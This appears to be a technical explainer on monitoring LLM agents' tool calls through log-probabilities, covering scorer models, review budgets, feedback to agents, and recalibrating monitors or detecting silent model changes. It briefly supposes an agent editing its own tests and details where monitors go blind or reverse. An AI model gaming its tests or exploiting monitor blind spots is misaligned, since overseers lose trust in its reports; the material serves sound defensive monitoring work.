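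The verdict also depends on how the operator obtains it. On xLAM, the verdict scored 0.720 when Zhao and colleagues read the scorer's freely generated next token, but was close to chance when they forced a choice between YES and NO. An operator should therefore test the exact prompt and method to be used in production.

### How large the scorer has to be

Argument likelihood hardly depends on the size of the scorer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the 14-billion version, the AUROC of argument likelihood changed by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons. Request-PMI's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 in its two comparisons. The verdict was significantly better with the larger scorer in six of nine comparisons. In the test of wrong function choices, for example, its AUROC was 0.629 with the larger model and 0.509 with the smaller one.

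An independent study of question answering supports this split. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer questions and a second model, with at most 8 billion parameters, score the answers. The score was the second model's perplexity, which is *e* raised to its average surprisal.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's perplexity on the answer had an average AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the answering model's own entropy. Asking the second model whether the answer was right gave 0.518 on the pairs tested. A small scorer may therefore assign a low probability to a wrong answer even when asking it whether the answer is right doesn't help.

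A second model is much less useful if it shares the first model's gaps. In one test on trivia questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored the answers of Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate. Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. A more capable second model helped on trivia, while on MMLU, models from different families made good pairs even at the same size.

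### Comparison with stated confidence

The scorer is a different model from the agent, and the operator can read its probabilities. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the scorer and changed only how they got its score. They first had it state its confidence in each call as a number from 0 to 100, then used the log-probability of its verdict. The log-probability's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of the six datasets and 0.02 higher on the sixth, where an argument was missing.

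This is the paper's best evidence that log-probabilities matter, because the model and the content of the prompt stayed the same. An operator who already has a language model judge the agent's actions and write down a score may be able to improve the monitor, without using a larger model, by reading the judge's probabilities instead. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that using a judge's full distribution of scores usually worked better than taking a single score.

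One problem with stated confidence is that models use only a few values. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter model used only eight values for 10,705 answers. A threshold can't separate answers that share a value, so moving it slightly may send thousands more answers to review or change nothing.

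The scorer's lead over the agent's own stated confidence is less impressive. Over 2,439 cases from five datasets, the verdict's AUROC was only 0.022 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.043. This average leaves out the tasks with a missing argument, where the verdict barely works. The results also varied by agent:

- On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the verdict scored 0.825 on 139 of A1's solutions, and A1's stated confidence scored 0.598. The scorer here was a larger open-weight model, not the inexpensive one.
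- On AppWorld, the other closed agent's stated confidence scored 0.914, about the same as the 0.919 for Qwen3-32B's verdict.
- On database queries, Qwen3-32B scored 0.685 and the agent's stated confidence 0.715.
- On xLAM, request-PMI beat the stated confidence of three open-weight agents by 0.07 to 0.28.

A scorer therefore adds most when the agent is a poor judge of its own work, as many agents seem to be. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

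### Comparison with resampling

Pan and colleagues compute some of their signals by resampling an agent's action and checking for agreement, which is also possible with a closed model. Zhao and colleagues tested this on xLAM with five samples per call. Their two closed agents repeated the same call 94% to 96% of the time, so there was almost no disagreement to measure. Resampling had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.62, and request-PMI beat it by 0.19 for one agent and 0.14 for the other. Resampling couldn't rank the calls on which all five samples agreed, but argument likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.72 on them.

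Resampling did much better with two open-weight agents whose answers varied more, reaching 0.76 to 0.81. No measure from the scoring model clearly beat it. An operator can find out which case applies by resampling only a few hundred calls and counting how many are identical.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* compares ways to predict whether a function call is correct, using eight open models that return log-probabilities. The call's total log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for an entropy measure based on ten further samples and 0.68 for asking the model whether its own call was right. Resampling can therefore predict correctness less well than log-probabilities, even when the samples vary.

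Another option is to have the second model do the task itself and compare the results. On grade-school maths problems, Gorbett and Jana got an AUROC of 0.898 by checking whether the two models reached the same answer, compared with 0.623 for perplexity. For the refund agent, the second model would choose an order number without seeing the agent's choice. This requires a full generation instead of one pass over existing text, but may well be worthwhile for a rare and expensive action.

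### Delay and human review

Scoring is fast because the scorer processes text that already exists. On one L40S graphics processor, Qwen3-14B took a median of 123 milliseconds for a verdict and 159 milliseconds for argument likelihood. Request-PMI needs a second pass. Zhao and colleagues measured these times one call at a time, with about 1,500 tokens of context. A long agent run can have far more context, and the 32-billion-parameter model, which gives better verdicts, would be slower.

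Zhao and colleagues suggest hiding the delay by running the scorer while the tool executes. That is fine for a search, but a refund would go through before its score arrived. The harness has to wait for the score before taking any action that can't be undone. It should also hold the action if the scorer fails to respond, whereas Zhao and colleagues' design lets the call proceed. Waiting a fraction of a second before each refund is a minor delay, and the operator can limit scoring to calls that write, delete or pay.

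To measure the benefit of human review, Zhao and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring half of the calls and sent the rest to a reviewer. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures. Sending a random half to review would catch 50% of the errors.

| Test | Errors among all cases | Errors in the accepted half | Share of errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 30.8% | 25.7% | 58% |
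| xLAM | 63.3% | 47.6% | 62% |
| xLAM, planted errors | 45.8% | 15.7% | 83% |
| NESTFUL, planted errors | 38.7% | 16.8% | 78% |
| tau2-bench, whole customer-service runs | 22.8% | 13.3% | 71% |

Planted errors were much easier to find than the agents' own mistakes. On BFCL, a reviewer would have to check half of all calls to catch 58% of the errors, which is hardly better than choosing calls at random.

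Few operators can review half of an agent's calls. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC reflects the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible review budget. An operator who can check one call in twenty should therefore measure how many errors the scorer catches at that budget.

Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the activations of three open models as they judged answers to maths problems. At 5%, it caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's verdict probability did, with a median gain of 7.4. Anyone who hosts a scorer could do the same, but they would need labelled examples. The classifier's AUROC also fell for every model when it was trained on one maths dataset and used on another, although Gulati and Wunder changed some other settings too.

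### Showing the score to the agent

The harness can also add the score to the tool result and let the agent decide what to do without involving a person. Zhao and colleagues tried this with their second closed agent on AppWorld and on NL2BASH, where the agent carries out requests with shell commands. They showed the agent the combined score after each step. As a control, they showed it random numbers between 0 and 1 instead.

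| What the agent saw | NL2BASH success (193 tasks) | AppWorld success (417 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Random numbers | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Real scores | 51.8% | 73.1% |

On NL2BASH, real scores raised success by 11.9 points. They also beat random numbers by 7.8 points, a significant difference, so the content of the scores seems to have helped. On AppWorld, real scores raised success by 13.7 points, but random numbers worked equally well, so the gain didn't depend on the log-probabilities. Perhaps seeing any rating made the agent check its work more often.

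Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tasks fail. Wrong code in AppWorld usually produces an error message that already shows the agent what went wrong. In a published set of NL2BASH runs, half of the wrong steps returned normal-looking output with no error. The scores the agent saw were also poor on AppWorld. Averaged over a task, they predicted success with an AUROC of 0.39, while run length had an AUROC of 0.608. This doesn't contradict the 0.894 for the verdict, which came from different tasks and a different way of rating actions.

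Without the random control, AppWorld would have looked like strong evidence for the scorer. Anyone testing feedback of this kind should include one.

### Errors that the call doesn't show

A scorer can only catch errors that are visible in the call and its context. It may well catch the wrong refund, because the context includes the customer's message and the order dates. Like the agent's own log-probabilities, a scorer can't reveal wrong data in the shop's records, and it has nothing to rate when the agent omits a necessary action. Most failures on tau2-bench are omissions, so Zhao and colleagues make no claim about individual calls there.

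They didn't test misconduct either. If an agent edits its own tests, a scorer might assign the edit a low probability, but it might also assign a high one because the edit is a natural next step.

The paper identifies its agents only by codes such as A1, so an operator can't look up how well the method worked for a particular closed model. Both closed agents come from the same model family. A provider's next model could be better at judging its own work, which would reduce the benefit, or could make mistakes that a 32-billion-parameter scorer doesn't detect.

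The study also doesn't show how much a scorer would add to a full behavioural monitor. Its main comparisons are with stated confidence and resampling. On AppWorld, the verdict also beat run length, but Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with a monitor that combines run length, tool errors and repeated actions, or add it to such a monitor.

A classifier trained on text may be a good alternative to scoring with another model's log-probabilities. For closed models, Alves and Vermeersch convert the context, question and answer into vectors and train a classifier to predict whether the answer is right. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the answering model's average token log-probability. This result may not carry over to tool calls, because nearly all the answers were short passages copied from a supplied text and the classifier needed thousands of graded examples. But an operator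 who already has thousands of labelled tool calls should try such a classifier before paying to host a scorer.

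## Keeping the signal valid when the model, task or settings change

A log-probability threshold works only for the model, temperature, prompt and tools used in the runs it was set on. Changing any of these can shift the log-probabilities of a normal run as much as a failure would.

Suppose the refund agent chooses its `refund` tool with a probability of 0.98, a surprisal of 0.02. The shop then adds a `partial_refund` tool. The agent still correctly chooses `refund`, but with a probability of 0.60, a surprisal of 0.51. A monitor that flags tool names with a surprisal above 0.4 would flag ordinary refunds. Changing the prompt can have the opposite effect. If the shop adds a sample refund call to the agent's instructions, the agent may copy its format with near certainty, which lowers the surprisal of right and wrong calls alike. The monitor raises fewer alarms, and people may not notice that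 it is also missing failures.

The following invented scores show the main ways a mismatch can appear, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| After the change | Three healthy runs | Three failed runs | AUROC | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| All scores rise | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| All scores fall | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
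| Ranking close to chance | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.56 | 2 | 1 |
| Signal reverses | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A new threshold is enough when all scores rise or fall together. If their ranking has changed, no threshold will fix the monitor, so the operator has to refit it or drop the signal.

### Moving a monitor to another model or task

Dubey fitted his three-channel monitor to healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same task, tools and plan for planting failures. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After he recalibrated it on Llama's own healthy runs, its AUROC was 0.885, so the Llama failures weren't unusually hard to detect. The monitor also scored near chance when moved from Qwen2.5 7B to the 3B version, but that test is less informative because the AUROC was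 only 0.556 even after recalibration.

These figures combine all three channels, and log-probabilities probably weren't the main problem, since removing them barely changed the monitor's AUROC in the ablation. One possible cause is the delay of each step, which varies with the model and the machine. The monitor uses the highest of its channel scores, so a single mismatched measurement could trigger an alarm on almost every run. Dubey leaves delay out of the released version because it depends on the machine. An operator who drops log-probabilities will still have to recalibrate the monitor for each new model.

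His evidence on temperature is less clear. The monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs at a temperature of 0.9, which Dubey attributes to the temperature. But the baseline for that test also came from runs at 0.9, so the figure doesn't show what happens when the temperature changes after the baseline is set. On another set of runs, the false-alarm rate was 16% at 0.9 and 17% at 0.2, although the monitor caught only 40% of failures at 0.9, compared with 54% at 0.2. The 36% may partly reflect a small baseline, as the test apparently had only 25 healthy runs for both fitting and testing.

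AgentStop, which depends more on log-probabilities, transferred fairly well between similar tasks. Pham and colleagues trained it on one of two sets of web questions and tested it on the other, using the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Compared with training on the test set's own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | SimpleQA | 0.66 at steps 2 to 4 | similar |
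| SimpleQA | FRAMES | 0.64 at steps 2 to 5 | similar at steps 2 and 3, lower at steps 4 and 5 (0.7 when trained on FRAMES) |

The threshold may not transfer as well as the ranking. The agent failed on 38% of FRAMES questions but only 14% of SimpleQA questions, so a classifier trained on FRAMES would probably overestimate the risk on SimpleQA and stop too many good runs.

AgentStop didn't transfer between the 30B model and the 1.7B model in either direction. This is weak evidence about transfer between models in general, because AgentStop couldn't predict the 1.7B model's failures even when trained on them. A transfer test between two models on which AgentStop works would be more useful. Pham and colleagues expect to retrain it for each new model, because log-probability distributions differ so much between models. They mention training one classifier on several models, with the model's name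 as a feature, but prefer separate classifiers because those are simpler to maintain.

### When likely calls are the wrong ones

A reversed signal is worse than an uninformative one because it makes the monitor rate failures as safer than successes. Zhao and colleagues found such a reversal with argument likelihood, a score based on the probability a second model assigns to the values in a tool call. In some settings, the second model assigned a higher probability to a generic or default value than to the unusual value the task required.

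For example, a customer might ask the shop to refund only her £12.50 delivery charge. Because most refunds are for the full amount, the scorer gives the wrong value, `amount="full"`, a probability of 0.6 (log-probability −0.51) and the correct amount a probability of 0.2 (−1.61). High likelihood is a warning sign if most of the agent's mistakes are like this, but low likelihood is the warning sign if the agent mostly picks wrong order numbers. The mix of requests can therefore change whether high or low likelihood suggests a mistake, even if the agent and scorer stay the same.

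Request-PMI can correct some of these cases. If the probabilities without her request were 0.95 for the full amount and 0.001 for £12.50, the full amount, which is the wrong call, would score −0.46, and £12.50, the right one, would score +5.30.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the labelled calls used to set a signal's direction must come from the setting where the operator will use the signal. Otherwise the signal may be reversed, and averaging it with a good one can produce a score worse than guessing.

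A few labels aren't enough to tell whether a signal has reversed. With ten correct and ten wrong calls, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.6 has about a 22% chance of appearing reversed, meaning that its measured AUROC falls below 0.5. With 50 of each, the chance is about 4%. Both figures use an approximation for the standard error of an AUROC.

What an agent's own probabilities indicate can also reverse, as happened with token entropy in two of Hathidara's three environments after he trained the model further. A provider's update could have the same effect without changing anything in the API. Monitors like Dubey's, which treat any departure from a healthy baseline as suspicious, work whether the signal rises or falls, but they still need a new baseline after the model changes.

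### Comparing tokens within one response

One way to make log-probabilities more comparable between models is to measure each token against the rest of its own response. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use this to find the useful parts of a model's mathematical reasoning. They subtract the response's average log-probability $\bar\ell$ from each token's log-probability $\ell_t$, then divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$:

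$$\text{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

The TokenProbe score is the share of a response's tokens whose log-probability is above the response's average.

TokenProbe stays the same if a new model changes every log-probability from $\ell_t$ to $a\ell_t+b$, with $a$ positive. The average becomes $a\bar\ell+b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_\ell$, so both $a$ and $b$ cancel. Real model changes are less regular, and so are temperature changes, which affect uncertain tokens differently from near-certain ones.

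In an ablation, Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen models with a DeepSeek-distilled model (one trained on a DeepSeek model's output). They report that absolute confidence and entropy measures inverted between the two families on every benchmark, while TokenProbe remained meaningful. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 9B, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the average TokenProbe only from 0.782 to 0.780.

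The same threshold still wouldn't work for every model. These are the average scores for correct and wrong answers on four sets of maths problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.742 | 0.714 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.757 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.851 | 0.793 |

Correct answers score higher than wrong ones for every model. But the Instruct model's wrong answers score higher than the other three models' correct ones, so a threshold set on any of those three would miss many of the Instruct model's mistakes.

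TokenProbe also has a serious weakness for monitoring tool calls. If 39 tokens in a 40-token call have a probability of 0.99 and the other is a wrong value, TokenProbe is 39/40 whether the wrong value had a probability of 0.35 or 0.001, so it ignores how unlikely the mistake was. Response length may also explain part of its success, since TokenProbe correlated more strongly with length than with accuracy in four of the five models tested.

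Even this relative measure can reverse. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to imitate shortened reasoning, some began making repetitive errors with highly predictable tokens, and confidence no longer indicated correctness. They haven't tested the method on agents, and they say it needs revalidating after a change in training.

### Detecting a change in the served model

A provider can change a model without changing its name, for example by compressing its weights or moving it to different hardware. Log-probabilities can reveal such changes even if they don't predict failure. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such changes that costs almost nothing.

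The test sends the prompt "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, because other users' requests in the same batch and the hardware that handles the request can affect them. The test therefore compares ten replies from one period with ten from another, rather than checking whether two replies match.

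For each token $i$, they average its log-probability over the ten replies in each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. If a token is missing from a reply's list, they substitute the lowest log-probability in that reply. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.30 before, and −0.52, −1.45 and −2.33 after, they differ by 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so $S$, the average difference, is 0.10. To check whether this could be chance, the test pools the 20 replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates $S$ each time. If only three of 1,000 random splits give 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the model or the system serving it has probably changed.

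Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, or the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. It distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.915, while two methods that compare the models' text reached 0.878 and 0.670. Changes made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, were harder to detect because they altered the model much less.

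At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two methods. Collecting ten new replies then takes ten hours, but sending all 20 requests every hour would still cost less than $3 a year.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a much stricter rule than in the laboratory test. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this rule could have missed small ones.

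The method needs an API that returns log-probabilities. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many providers' models. In 2025, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities, including those for all the available xAI models and several from the DeepSeek and Mistral families. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request, which would raise the cost of hourly requests to about $1.70 a year.

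A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether the agent monitor still works. The test also can't detect changes in the operator's own prompt or tools, and it may miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes answers shorter. The test is best used to trigger the checks below, including for monitors that use only behavioural signals.

### What to check after a change

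These checks apply after any change to the model, temperature, prompt or tools, in this order:

1. Confirm that the API still returns log-probabilities for the tokens the monitor uses, with the production settings. The number of alternatives should also be the same as before, because it affects entropy estimates.

2. Run the agent on a fixed set of tasks with checkable outcomes, and compare its successful runs with earlier ones. Reasoning, tool names and arguments need separate comparisons, as do length and delay. The permutation test that Chauvin and colleagues use would work here too, if the operator shuffles whole runs instead of individual tokens. The old monitor should also score the new runs. If its false-alarm rate has risen to 75%, as it did when Dubey moved his monitor to Llama, the chance that five healthy runs all pass is only about one in 1,000.

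3. Refit the monitor if the distributions differ. With a classifier, the operator should also use the new successes and failures to check the direction of each signal.

4. Estimate the false-alarm rate again on successful runs that weren't used for refitting or setting the threshold. It takes about 150 such runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate is 10% instead of 5%. Until then, the operator should avoid letting the monitor stop runs automatically.

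5. Repeat the ablation on the refitted monitor, since an update can make log-probabilities more or less useful. If they no longer help, removing them leaves one less channel to recalibrate after the next change.
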